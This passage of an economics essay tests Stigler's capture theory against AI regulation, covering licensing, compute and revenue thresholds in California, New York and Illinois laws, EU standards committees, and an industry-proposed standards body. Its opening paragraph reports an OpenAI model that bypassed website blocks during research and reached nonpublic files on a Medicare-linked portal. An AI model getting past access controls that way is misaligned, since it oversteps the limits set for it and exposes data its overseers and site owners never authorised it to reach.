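The plan's origins fit the public-interest theory better than Stigler's. In June an OpenAI model researching public spending on medicines bypassed website blocks and reached nonpublic files on a portal connected with Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The public did not learn of it until September. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, then told the committee that the company would support mandatory reporting of such incidents. Accepting a rule after an embarrassing accident is weaker evidence that the industry acquired the regulation than campaigning for it beforehand would be. There is also little domestic industry to protect, since American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models.

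### Stigler's occupations as a guide to AI

Stigler's work on occupations suggests which groups are likely to obtain a licence. Besides the characteristics he used to predict licensing in each state, he considered how long people stay in an occupation, because someone who will practise for thirty years gains more from keeping others out than someone who will leave after two. His crude measure of length of stay, based on members' ages in 1950 and 1960, showed almost no difference between licensed and unlicensed professions.

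Nobody has tested these characteristics on AI developers. The table applies them by analogy, with companies in place of practitioners, and its last two columns are inferences.

| Characteristic | Why Stigler thought it mattered | AI developers | Effect on the chance of a licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | More members have more votes | Few companies, with few employees | Lowers it |
| Income | Richer members have more to gain | Very large sums at stake | Raises it |
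| Concentration | Neighbours organise more easily | A handful of leading companies, many near San Francisco | Raises it |
| Length of stay | Long careers make closed entry more valuable | The technical lead changes hands often | Uncertain |
| Organised opponents | Business employers resist paying more | Business customers, investors and some rival developers | Lowers it |
| Extent of the market | Buyers can go outside the area a licence covers | Worldwide | Lowers it |

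Two of the characteristics are reasons to expect a licence and three are reasons to doubt it, but they don't deserve equal weight. The widest gap in Stigler's comparison of professions concerned business employers, whose equivalent for AI is business customers. A bank that spends $20 million a year on AI would pay $2 million more if licensing raised prices by 10 per cent, enough to hire a lobbyist.

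A country can apply its rules to everyone who sells there, as Australia plans to do, so the worldwide market is a weaker obstacle to licensing than it looks. The American oil quotas controlled foreign supply in the same way. Models that anyone can download and run are much harder to control.

On balance, the occupational evidence suggests that AI developers would have trouble securing a licensing regime, and so far none of the three English-speaking countries has adopted one. But Stigler also conjectured that concentrated industries can put more resources into a campaign, which would make licensing more likely. Since some part of his theory fits either outcome, the result is only weak evidence for or against the theory.

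Stigler predicted that companies would seek control over entry whether or not they got it, so what they wanted is a better test of his theory than whether they succeeded. In 2023 OpenAI and Microsoft sought such control. By May 2025, however, Altman was telling senators that requiring government approval before a model's release would be disastrous. In 2026 he praised a proposal by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for a self-regulatory organisation to review models before release. Ramzanali and Lenhart note a report that Mark Zuckerberg told President Trump in a private call that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea.

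On the available evidence, the fairest reading is that the leading companies disagreed about entry control and at least one changed its mind, which a theory of a united industry would not predict. A follower of Stigler could still explain each of these positions. For example, Altman may have wanted a licence when OpenAI was well ahead, and lost interest when he no longer expected to influence its terms. That is plausible, but nobody has produced evidence for it.

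### The arguments for and against a licence

The safety case for licensing is that a fine or lawsuit would come too late to prevent the harm a dangerous model causes, though the prospect of one might make the developer more careful. Governments require medicines to be approved before sale for much the same reason. Anderljung and colleagues argue that dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers have trouble preventing misuse of a widely used model, and that models can spread quickly. If a developer publishes a model's parameters, or a thief copies them, no court can recall them.

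This reasoning may require a licence to train a model as well as one to release it. After the Medicare incident, Kwon said that OpenAI had added monitoring so that its staff could stop training if a model used the internet in a way it wasn't supposed to. A licence required only for release would not cover that kind of accident. But a licence to train would restrict entry much more, because officials would have to judge a model that doesn't exist yet. They would have little evidence except the applicant's reputation, which a new company doesn't have.

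Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists then at Princeton, argued in *Licensing Is Neither Feasible nor Effective for Addressing AI Risks* (2023) that the cost of training a model of a given ability keeps falling. A licensing office would therefore have to watch more people each year to control the same ability. They also feared that licensing would leave the world dependent on a few companies' models, so that a single flaw could affect everyone at once.

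Their point about cost is a strong argument against a permanent ban on a dangerous ability, but a weaker one against licensing only frontier models, which are still extremely expensive to train and have few developers. Such a licence would delay the spread of a dangerous ability, not prevent it. The delay might be worthwhile if the authorities used it to prepare, for example by fixing software that the new models could attack.

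Jeremy Howard, a founder of the AI teaching organisation fast.ai, replied to Anderljung and colleagues in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He argued that nobody can guarantee the safety of a general-purpose tool, because its safety depends on what people do with it. He wanted governments to regulate uses of AI instead of its development. He also warned that licensing would give a few companies and governments full access to the most powerful models while everyone else got a restricted version, and he considered that concentration of power a danger in itself. He and the supporters of licences disagree largely about whether a few holders of a very capable model are more dangerous than many, a question economics can't settle.

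*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, by a group of mostly Stanford researchers led by Neel Guha, describes a practical difficulty with licensing. Officials need a way to distinguish safe models from unsafe ones, and researchers have not agreed on the tests. The paper also describes a conflict between licensing and the goal of a competitive market. The two problems make each other worse because officials have to use their discretion when there is no reliable test.

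None of these objections requires a corrupt official or a scheming company. Reason adds the example of Elizabeth I of England, who granted printing rights to a member of the printers' guild to try to control what people could print. The arrangement protected the printer from competitors and gave the Crown a means of censorship. A similar bargain could tempt a government that licensed AI models.

### An honest regulator may favour incumbents too

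If a country licensed frontier models, established developers could get their approvals much faster than new ones even if the regulator had not been captured. Daniel Carpenter's *Protection without Capture* (2004) models a neutral regulator that learns more by waiting and can't easily take back an approval, so it holds off until it is confident enough. It reaches that point sooner with companies whose products it already knows.

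A simplified example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose the regulator scores each model for harm, with higher scores being worse, and approves a model once it is 95 per cent sure that the true score is below 8. It expects a score of 4 before any tests, and the tests also average 4. Its uncertainty, measured as a standard deviation, starts at 10. If each test is as uncertain as the first guess, *n* results reduce this to 10/√(1 + *n*). The regulator therefore approves when

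4 + 1.645 × 10/√(1 + *n*) ≤ 8

which takes 16 results. An established developer that already has 12 relevant results from earlier models needs four more, while a newcomer needs all 16. At one test a month, the first waits four months and the second sixteen. The two models are equally safe, and nobody has lobbied anyone.

Early entrants can also benefit from public pressure on the regulator. When a disease has no treatment, patients press the regulator hard to approve the first drug. Once they have it, they press less for the second, and the regulator can take longer to review it. The first company then has a period without competition, although the regulator was responding to patients and not to the company.

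The twelve-month difference in the example can't show whether the regulator is honest, because an honest regulator would produce it too. Someone using Stigler's method of judging a policy by its effects would still take it as evidence that the licence existed to protect established developers. Even accident records could mislead, since the regulator might approve riskier models from companies it knows well, simply because it is surer of how risky they are. In the example, it would approve a model with an estimated score as high as 5.6 if it had 48 results, but no higher than 4.0 if it had 16.

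Carpenter's argument does not excuse every regulator that delays newcomers. A regulator's need to learn about newcomers explains why they wait longer, but not why they should wait forever. The Civil Aeronautics Board had 33 years to let one new trunk airline try a few routes and see how it performed, so uncertainty is a poor explanation for its record. An honest regulator also has a reason to help newcomers supply evidence, for instance by accepting tests they have already passed in another country. A regulator that refused such evidence without a good reason would look much more suspicious than one that was merely slow.

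Learning may also explain less of the faster approval of established developers in AI than it does in medicine. If dangerous capabilities appear unexpectedly, as Anderljung and colleagues argue, a developer's last model is a poor guide to its next. If the established developer's 12 old results counted as only three new ones, it would need 13 more tests, and its lead over the newcomer would shrink from twelve months to three. If a regulator still approved its models a year sooner, learning alone would not explain the gap.

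## Compute thresholds and reporting duties: who is covered

A developer that only has to file reports can release its model without waiting for approval. Lawmakers still have to decide which developers must report. The main laws on catastrophic AI risk base this on training compute, which three American states combine with revenue.

### Counting operations

By the rule of thumb given earlier, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token: two to process the token and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. For a model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, that makes

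6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The compute threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP in the European Union and 10²⁶ under the American state laws. This model is well above the first and just over a third of the second, so its developer would have duties in the EU but none under the state laws.

Computing costs money, so a compute threshold is also a rough test of wealth. Suppose a chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. Then 10²⁶ operations would take about 69 million chip-hours and cost about $140 million, while 10²⁵ would cost about $14 million. SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, had both a compute threshold and a cost threshold. It would have covered models that took 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

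The state laws count the original training run and any later training by the developer. The developer of the 400-billion-parameter model would therefore reach the American threshold after another 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP of fine-tuning, nearly twice what the first run took. A startup that adapts another developer's published model seems to be exempt in California and New York, because those laws cover a person who has used, or intends to use, enough compute to reach the threshold.

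### Five rules

California's law was the first among the states, and AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces its text. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* copy many of the California law's definitions almost word for word. In *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine sees a common model of state regulation emerging.

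| Rule | Compute line (FLOP) | Revenue line | Main duties | Maximum penalty | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶; 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | None | Tell the federal government about training, the security of the model's parameters and the results of safety tests | None stated in the order | October 2023 to January 2025, when President Trump rescinded it |
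| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | None | Notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, guard against theft | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | $500 million for the heavier duties | All: a short report on each new model, and incident reports within 15 days. Above the revenue line: publish and follow a safety framework, and summarise risk assessments | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
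| New York RAISE Act, as amended | 10²⁶ | As California | As California, but with incident reports within 72 hours. Above the revenue line: register every two years and share the regulator's costs | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10²⁶ | As California | As New York, with yearly registration and a yearly independent audit above the revenue line | As New York | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |

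The states call anyone who trains a model above the compute line a frontier developer. A frontier developer is large if it had more than $500 million in revenue from any source in the previous year, counting the companies it controls and those that control it. A large developer's framework must explain how it handles catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is the risk that a model will contribute to an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The definition covers only incidents to which the model contributes by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or by escaping control.

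All three states apply their civil penalties only to large frontier developers. A smaller company that trains a frontier model still has to publish the short report and disclose incidents, but the penalty clauses don't apply to it.

Even the large companies face small fines by European standards. At 3 per cent of revenue, a single EU fine for a company with sales of $10 billion could be $300 million, 300 times California's maximum for one violation. SB 1047 would have allowed penalties of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or $14 million for the $140 million training run above, and up to 30 per cent for repeat offences.

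New York's registration rule is worded like a licence. No large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid its share of the regulator's costs. But the statement only has to identify the company, its addresses, its main owners and people to contact, and the act gives officials no power to reject a company because its model is dangerous. The office that receives the statements is part of the Department of Financial Services, which also issues the BitLicense. The office would need new powers from the legislature to use registration to control entry.

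### Two predictions

If small AI developers have the kind of political influence that Stigler saw in small oil refiners, legislators will exempt them and apply the reporting duties only to the leading developers. A compute threshold would then help newcomers rather than keep them out, because their legal costs would be lower than those of the companies they were trying to catch.

Critics who suspect capture expect the leading developers to accept duties they already meet. The law then costs them little, while a challenger that reaches the compute threshold has to build in a few months what the leaders built over years. Because growth triggers the duties, this burden arrives just as the challenger becomes a serious competitor.

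| Evidence | If politics spares small firms | If the leaders use the line against challengers |
|---|---|---|
| Who proposed the line | Lawmakers or small firms push it up | Leaders push for a line low enough to catch challengers |
| Who stays just beneath it | Few firms, because newcomers can afford to cross | Challengers hold back to avoid the cost |
| What the duties add | Leaders have to do costly new things | Leaders carry on as before |
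| Who may move it | Legislators raise it as the industry grows | Leaders persuade officials to leave it or lower it |

Both predictions could be correct about different companies. Small refiners had political weight because there were many of them, each with a representative in Congress. Thousands of small AI companies are in a similar position, but they are far below the threshold. The company with the most to lose from a threshold is one with, say, $400 million in sales and a frontier model in training. There may be only one or two such companies at a time, and future ones can't lobby yet.

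### Who chose the figures

Researchers at leading companies helped make the case for measuring compute. In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues, some of whom worked for those companies, suggested that regulators start with models trained on a very large amount of compute. The federal order set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations that October, and state legislators kept the number. The companies' involvement is only a weak reason to suspect capture, since outsiders had few other ways to identify a frontier model before its release.

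An earlier draft of SB 53, which three advocacy groups sponsored, set the revenue threshold at $100 million. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the increase to $500 million among the changes made to meet opponents' concerns. A frontier developer with sales of $300 million would have faced the full duties under the draft but faces only the lighter ones under the law. This goes against the idea that leading firms designed the threshold to burden challengers, at least in California. Stigler's reasoning about small firms would predict the increase, although the committee doesn't say which opponents asked for it.

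The same round of changes also helped the leading companies. Legislators dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. They also let companies withhold from the public their assessments of risks from internal use. A fairly generous exemption for smaller companies and lighter duties for large ones look more like the kind of compromise Peltzman described than a victory for one side. If the industry's opposition moved the bill away from the public interest, the right charge is corrosive capture.

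Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that she thought its duties were too broad and too vague, and had agreed on changes with the legislature before signing. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* says the amendments replaced compute with revenue as the test of who counts as a large developer, and cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million.

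### Who is covered, and who might stop short

Few companies are above the American threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* puts the number of models above it at only a handful, and cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. These figures count models, so if six companies trained all 30, the laws would still cover six companies. The figures also omit developers that have started training a frontier model but haven't finished, whom the laws also cover.

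A better count should come soon, because New York and Illinois will each publish a list of registered large frontier developers. The lists should include companies based elsewhere. Crowell & Moring point out that the laws cover any developer whose models are available to people in those states, and so practically every major developer in the world.

For now the burden falls on the leading companies, as the small-firm prediction implies. It is much harder to find out whether challengers are deliberately staying below the thresholds. Economists could look for an unusual number of companies with revenue just under $500 million, or of models trained with just under 10²⁶ operations. But California's law has been in force for less than a year, private companies needn't publish their revenue, and developers often keep their training compute secret.

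Suppose crossing the $500 million revenue line brings duties that cost a company $3 million a year, and the company keeps 40 cents of each extra dollar of sales. It would recover the cost with $7.5 million of extra sales, so it has a reason to stay below the line only if its sales would otherwise be between $500 million and $507.5 million. If the duties cost $30 million a year, that range would extend to $575 million. Under these assumptions, the revenue line would discourage very little growth unless the duties became far more expensive.

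The compute threshold should be even less of a deterrent. A company with sales below $500 million that crosses it has only to file the short report, report incidents, be honest about catastrophic risks and protect whistleblowers. A large company might keep a model just under 10²⁶ operations to avoid publishing a risk assessment for it, but critics of entry barriers are worried about rules that keep newcomers out, and this would be a leader avoiding its own duties.

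### What the duties add

The best evidence for the capture reading is in the laws themselves. California's legislature found that the major developers were already writing and publishing safety frameworks, and New York's legislature repeated the finding. Companies can also include the information required for the transparency report in the technical description, often called a system card, that many already publish with a new model.

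Legislators had a public-interest reason for writing existing practice into law. Companies can abandon a voluntary practice when it becomes inconvenient, and both legislatures found that some developers weren't publishing enough. If four careful companies publish frameworks and a fifth doesn't, requiring one changes only the fifth company's behaviour. That effect is consistent with both a good safety law and an attempt to raise a rival's costs.

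The laws also require more than the leading developers were already doing. A large developer now has to obey its own framework or risk a fine. It must send California officials regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, which the public may never see, and give employees an anonymous way to report danger. However, the company largely decides what its framework contains. According to the committee's analysis, SB 53 prescribes no particular standards for it. A challenger could comply with a short and modest framework, so this duty is a weak barrier to entry. It may also be a weak safety measure, because a company can limit its obligations by promising less.

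The audit is Illinois's most burdensome addition, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York has a similar requirement. Each year a large developer must hire an outside auditor with experience of frontier-model safety. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the result. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, so the auditor is still tempted to keep quiet, as in Laffont and Tirole's model. To limit this temptation, the law requires the developer to publish the auditor's report, but allows it to redact trade secrets and other sensitive material.

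A $2 million audit would cost a company that had just reached the $500 million revenue threshold 0.4 per cent of its revenue. Market leaders would pay a smaller share, but the audit is unlikely to drive the smaller company out of the market, so the leaders would probably gain nothing from it. The threshold could still help them against smaller rivals if legislators later attached expensive duties to it.

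New York and Illinois also make large developers fund the regulator in "pro rata" shares, without specifying what the shares are proportional to. Suppose the office costs $6 million a year and covers six companies with combined sales of $60 billion, one of which has sales of only $600 million. That company would pay $1 million if officials split the cost equally, but $60,000 if they split it in proportion to revenue. Nobody outside the industry is likely to notice which rule officials choose, so the choice would be a good place to look for the influence Stigler described.

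### Who may move the line

The effect of a threshold can change even if no one amends it. If the price of computing halved, a training run at the American compute threshold would cost $70 million instead of $140 million, and poorer companies would begin to cross it. Inflation also lowers the revenue threshold in real terms, because nothing in the laws adjusts the $500 million. Thresholds that spare small firms in 2026 could cover many more of them by 2030. Companies that wanted to burden their challengers would only have to oppose updates to the thresholds.

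California's legislature kept the power to decide which developers count as large. A July 2025 version of SB 53 would have let the attorney general redefine the term by regulation. The final law instead requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend changes every year, which the legislature can adopt only by passing a new law. The department must consider the views of academics, industry, open-source developers and government bodies. In its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, it invited comments until 1 June 2026 and said it might publish them with the senders' names. The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, according to the California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*.

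Taking the power to change the threshold away from one official made it pointless to lobby that official quietly, but it also made the threshold harder to update. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* argues that the law's value depends partly on whether the state keeps its definition of the frontier current. The legislature has to vote on every change, and large companies are better placed than a future challenger to influence it. The department must also follow a federal definition if one exists and suits the law's purposes, so companies that shaped a federal threshold could influence California's too.

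New York's office can write rules and add reporting requirements, but the compute and revenue thresholds are set by statute. The office will begin recommending updates in 2028, and Illinois's agency will do so in 2029. California's public comments should provide the first direct evidence of who wants the thresholds changed, and in which direction. If the leading AI companies ask for a lower revenue threshold, that will support the capture interpretation, while a request for a higher one will count against it.

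### Why compute is wearing out as a measure

Training compute was a good guide to a model's ability while developers improved models mainly by making them larger and training them on more data. Three developments have weakened the connection between compute and ability.

Better methods reduce the compute needed to reach a given ability. If they halve it every year, a model that takes 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would take 5 × 10²⁵ in two years. That is half the American threshold, but the model could do the same harm. California's legislature anticipated this and wrote in its findings that smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law.

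Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, gives the small model much of the large one's ability at a fraction of the cost. A 20-billion-parameter model trained this way on 10 trillion tokens would take 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 1 per cent of the American threshold. The state laws count the compute used for fine-tuning and other changes to an existing model, but a distilled model is a new one, so the compute used to train the large model doesn't seem to count. Challengers can therefore enter the market cheaply, and a leading developer can release a capable small model without the report required for a frontier model.

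Developers also use more compute after pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from text. The state laws count the compute used for reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers, but not the compute the model uses when it answers questions. If a developer lets its model write 100,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers instead of 1,000, the answer takes roughly 100 times as much compute and may be much better, but the training compute doesn't change.

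Some dangerous models need little compute. In his veto of SB 1047, Newsom warned that small, specialised models might be as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered, or even more dangerous. The committee's analysis describes a 2022 experiment in which researchers altered a drug-discovery system to seek toxic molecules. It produced 40,000 candidates for chemical weapons in under six hours. The state laws would not cover such a system at any size, because they apply only to general-purpose models. Anderljung and colleagues deliberately leave out narrow systems, which they think more targeted laws suit better.

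Defenders of compute thresholds accept much of this. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Newsom commissioned after his veto, calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools". A developer can estimate its compute before training starts, so it knows whether the law will apply. The calculation is simple, and an outsider with access to the records can check it. A compute threshold also spares people who could not afford lawyers, since the developers it covers can spend $140 million on training. Anderljung and colleagues saw compute as a first filter that regulators would refine as they learned which models were dangerous.

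### What could replace it

A law could set the threshold by what a model can do. This comes closest to the actual concern, but the developer would only learn whether it was covered after training and testing the model, and researchers still disagree about the tests. It would also give developers a reason to test badly, because a company that avoided looking for a dangerous ability could truthfully say it hadn't found one.

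An entity-based threshold applies to the company instead of the model, so a large developer has duties for everything it builds, including distilled models. The states have partly adopted this approach with a revenue threshold, but it applies only to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model above 10²⁶ FLOP. A company with $10 billion in sales and several very efficient models just below the compute threshold would have no duties under these state rules.

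Under a revenue threshold, a laboratory that raised $5 billion from investors but had nothing to sell could train the most capable model in the world and still count as a small developer. A threshold based on annual spending on AI research and development would cover that laboratory and exempt a large retailer that trained one model but spent little on research. But accountants can disagree about what counts as research, and a company near the threshold would have a reason to label its spending as something else.

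Because the state laws use a revenue test, a well-funded newcomer can avoid the heavier duties until it has customers. A spending test would apply to it from the start. Capture theory therefore suggests that established companies wanting to burden such a rival should prefer a spending test. That test might still be better for the public, because a model can be dangerous before anyone pays to use it.

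The EU combines a fixed threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP with official discretion. According to Bommasani and colleagues, officials can also consider a model's parameters, training data, cost, energy use, test results and reach, including whether it has at least 10,000 registered business users. A panel of scientists can alert them to a dangerous model below the threshold. This discretion makes the rule harder to evade, but it also lets companies lobby over which models are covered. An established developer could urge the Commission to designate a rival's model. A developer above the threshold can argue that its own model poses no systemic risk, which will be easier for a company with a large legal department than for a newcomer.

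## Safety standards: who writes and funds them

California makes large developers publish and follow a safety framework but lets them decide most of what it says. The EU's AI Act also leaves a gap. It requires any risk that remains in a high-risk system, such as software that ranks job applicants, to be "acceptable", but doesn't define how much bias is acceptable. The EU left such questions, which legislators or judges normally settle, to the committees that write technical standards.

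### How a voluntary document gains legal force

A voluntary standard becomes binding if a statute requires firms to follow it, or if a government bans the sale of products that don't meet it. The EU uses a milder method called the presumption of conformity, under which following an approved standard counts as obeying the law. A company may prove compliance another way, but it then has to persuade the authorities itself, so most companies follow the standard.

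Since 1985, EU legislators have confined many product laws to "essential requirements" and left the technical details to standards. In a reply to the European Ombudsman, the European Commission said that it asks a European standards organisation for a standard, specialists draft it, and the Commission checks the draft against the law. If the draft passes, the Commission lists it in the EU's official journal, and products that follow the standard are then presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. The Commission can reject a draft, but it cannot change technical content that meets the legal requirements.

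Capture theory predicts that producers will dominate standards committees, because they employ most of the experts and can afford to send them. Suppose it costs €100,000 a year in fees, travel and salary to keep one person on a committee. A company that sells hiring software and expects a lenient standard to save it €2 million a year can send five people and still gain €1.5 million a year. The job applicants its software rejects might lose more than that in total, but none of them will pay €100,000 for a seat, and a charity representing them would face the free-rider problem.

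Producers can also supply the first draft. In Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025), Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties explains that a committee often starts without a draft, so companies that already have an internal policy can shape the discussion. If the committee adopts one company's policy, that company can keep its procedures while its competitors have to rewrite theirs. Salop and Scheffman had this kind of product standard in mind when they wrote about raising rivals' costs.

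Standards for the most advanced AI may have little else to start from. Roberts and Ziosi (2025), in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, find it unclear what to standardise, when, and who should decide.

### The committee behind the AI Act's standards

Two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, set up Joint Technical Committee 21 in June 2021 to write standards for AI. In 2023 the European Commission asked them to cover ten topics, including risk management, transparency and human oversight. Earlier standards of this type dealt with product safety, such as how easily a toy catches fire. The AI standards also have to protect fundamental rights, and engineers have no special authority on how much discrimination a society should accept.

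Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, searched online for people who said they worked on the committee and found 143. Of these, 55 per cent represented companies (54) or consultancies (24). Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and 13 from civil society.

The count covers less than half of the committee. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) puts the membership at more than 300 experts from over 20 countries. If there were exactly 300, the share from companies and consultancies would be between 26 per cent, if the 78 people counted were the only ones, and 78 per cent, if all 157 people missing from the count also worked for either. Consultants looking for clients may also be more likely than other members to advertise their committee work on LinkedIn, which would make them overrepresented in the count. But the Commission conceded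 to Corporate Europe Observatory that industry supplied the majority of participants, and called this a "functional feature" of highly technical standards.

It is less clear whether large American companies dominate. They employed nearly a quarter of the 54 company representatives, or about 13 people, which is as many as civil society had. More than half of the 54 worked for European companies. But head counts may understate the multinationals' influence, because a company with offices in several countries can join several national delegations. One anonymous expert recalled hearing people from seven countries make very similar points, then realising that they all had the same line manager. Consultants also don't have to disclose whom they represent.

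Outsiders can't easily check who writes the standards, because the standards organisations forbid participants to reveal who else attends or whom they work for. When Corporate Europe Observatory asked for the experts' affiliations, the Commission replied that it had no documents showing them, although seven of its officials were registered as observers on the committee.

The Commission's main answer is that it will review the finished standards. In February 2025 about a dozen officials practised by reviewing all the drafts. The European Parliament and national governments can object to a standard even after the Commission has approved it. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) adds that people who don't belong to a standards organisation can comment on drafts during a public enquiry. These checks should catch a standard that clearly contradicts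 the law, but they will work less well where the law is vague, because officials can't easily prove that a committee has misjudged what is "acceptable".

The committee's chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, told Corporate Europe Observatory that many participants prefer standards based on best practice to enforceable requirements. If they got their way, the result would be corrosive capture. Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025) worry instead, in *Making digital regulation work*, that standards will become barriers to entry, especially for startups. Kilian runs an AI testing company and sits on the board of the German AI industry association, so he too has an interest in the outcome. Both complaints could be correct. A standard that demanded 200 pages of documentation and no particular result would burden a startup without protecting job applicants. But the committee was still drafting when the Commission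 replied to the Ombudsman, so the evidence was about who was writing the standards rather than their content.

### The EU Code of Practice

The committee's standards cover high-risk uses of AI. For general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, the EU first produced a voluntary Code of Practice. According to *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025), drafting began in September 2024, with independent experts chairing four working groups and nearly 1,000 participants from industry, civil society and universities. The Commission published the final text on 10 July 2025, after three drafts and a delay of about two months. The code adds no legal duties and helps companies meet the ones they already have, according to Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*.

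With so many participants, no company could dominate by numbers, so critics concentrated on access. Nemitz and Oueslati complained that the Commission gave a few leading American companies privileged access near the end. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* made a similar charge, concluding that technology companies had "enjoyed structural advantages" and weakened the rules (reported in Kroet, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, 2025). The American government also wrote to the Commission to oppose the Code. Campaigners then alleged that consultancies the Commission had hired to help draft the Code had conflicts of interest (Kroet, *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, 2025).

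Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) notes that some participants praised the openness of the drafting process but thought its speed and technical difficulty kept people out. A company's legal department can study a long draft in two weeks, but a charity with one policy officer can't. Companies would have this advantage even without special meetings, and inviting another thousand participants wouldn't remove it.

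Access gives a company a chance to influence the text but doesn't prove that the company succeeded. A researcher could compare the drafts with the companies' requests, as LobbyPlag did for the GDPR. Even a clear match would not make the Code an example of regulation acquired by the industry, since the companies were trying to reduce its requirements. If the weakened Code still improved safety, Carpenter and Moss would call the capture weak.

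### From a federal watchdog to a private one

In the United States, the leading developers proposed the standards body themselves. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (14 July 2026), Hassabis called for an organisation similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private body that makes and enforces rules for American brokers. Brokers fund it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises it.

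Hassabis wanted most of the money to come from industry, because the body would need expensive specialists and a lot of computing power. It would choose benchmarks, or standard tests of ability, and any model that scored high enough would count as a frontier model. At first, developers would voluntarily submit these models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests proved reliable, every frontier model, American or foreign, open or closed, would have to pass them before being deployed in the United States. Less capable models would be exempt. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers.

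In its later form this would be a licence to release, and companies that already held one would help fund the office that issued it. The body would also set its own threshold. California's legislature has to vote before the state's revenue threshold can change, but the new body could change its benchmarks every few months. That would keep them up to date as models improved, but it would also let the body set them just low enough to catch a particular challenger.

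The review would be fairly cheap if it stayed within 30 days. It would cost the developer in the earlier example, which spends $50 million a month on staff and computers, at most $50 million. The greater danger for a newcomer would be failing a test and having to wait for another, and Hassabis set no deadline for the retest.

The people whom the plan would regulate supported it. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) found that Hassabis, Altman and Amodei broadly agreed on outside testing before release and on a single American-led system with power to limit access to dangerous models. Altman had told senators a year earlier that compulsory government approval would be disastrous, but he apparently found approval more acceptable from a body that his own company helped to fund.

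The administration was already considering something similar. *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a Bloomberg story in Claims Journal, reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent regulator under the SEC. The White House chief of staff was reviewing the plan. Technology executives had complained that the June restrictions on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models were improvised, and officials wanted to give them more certainty. The plan would also give Wall Street and Silicon Valley a larger role in setting the standards.

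In July 2026 the White House was drafting voluntary standards under a June executive order. Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) cites a report that officials had sent a draft to the leading developers by 27 July and were collecting their comments. The draft was still not public at the end of the month.

According to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, plans for a federal watchdog stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration. On 14 September President Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

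OpenAI confirmed the next day that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body based on Hassabis's idea, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies intended to proceed without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027. The body's provisional name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Stan adds that it would reportedly set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and certify outside auditors.

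| | Hassabis's framework | Treasury-backed plan | Standards Authority for Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
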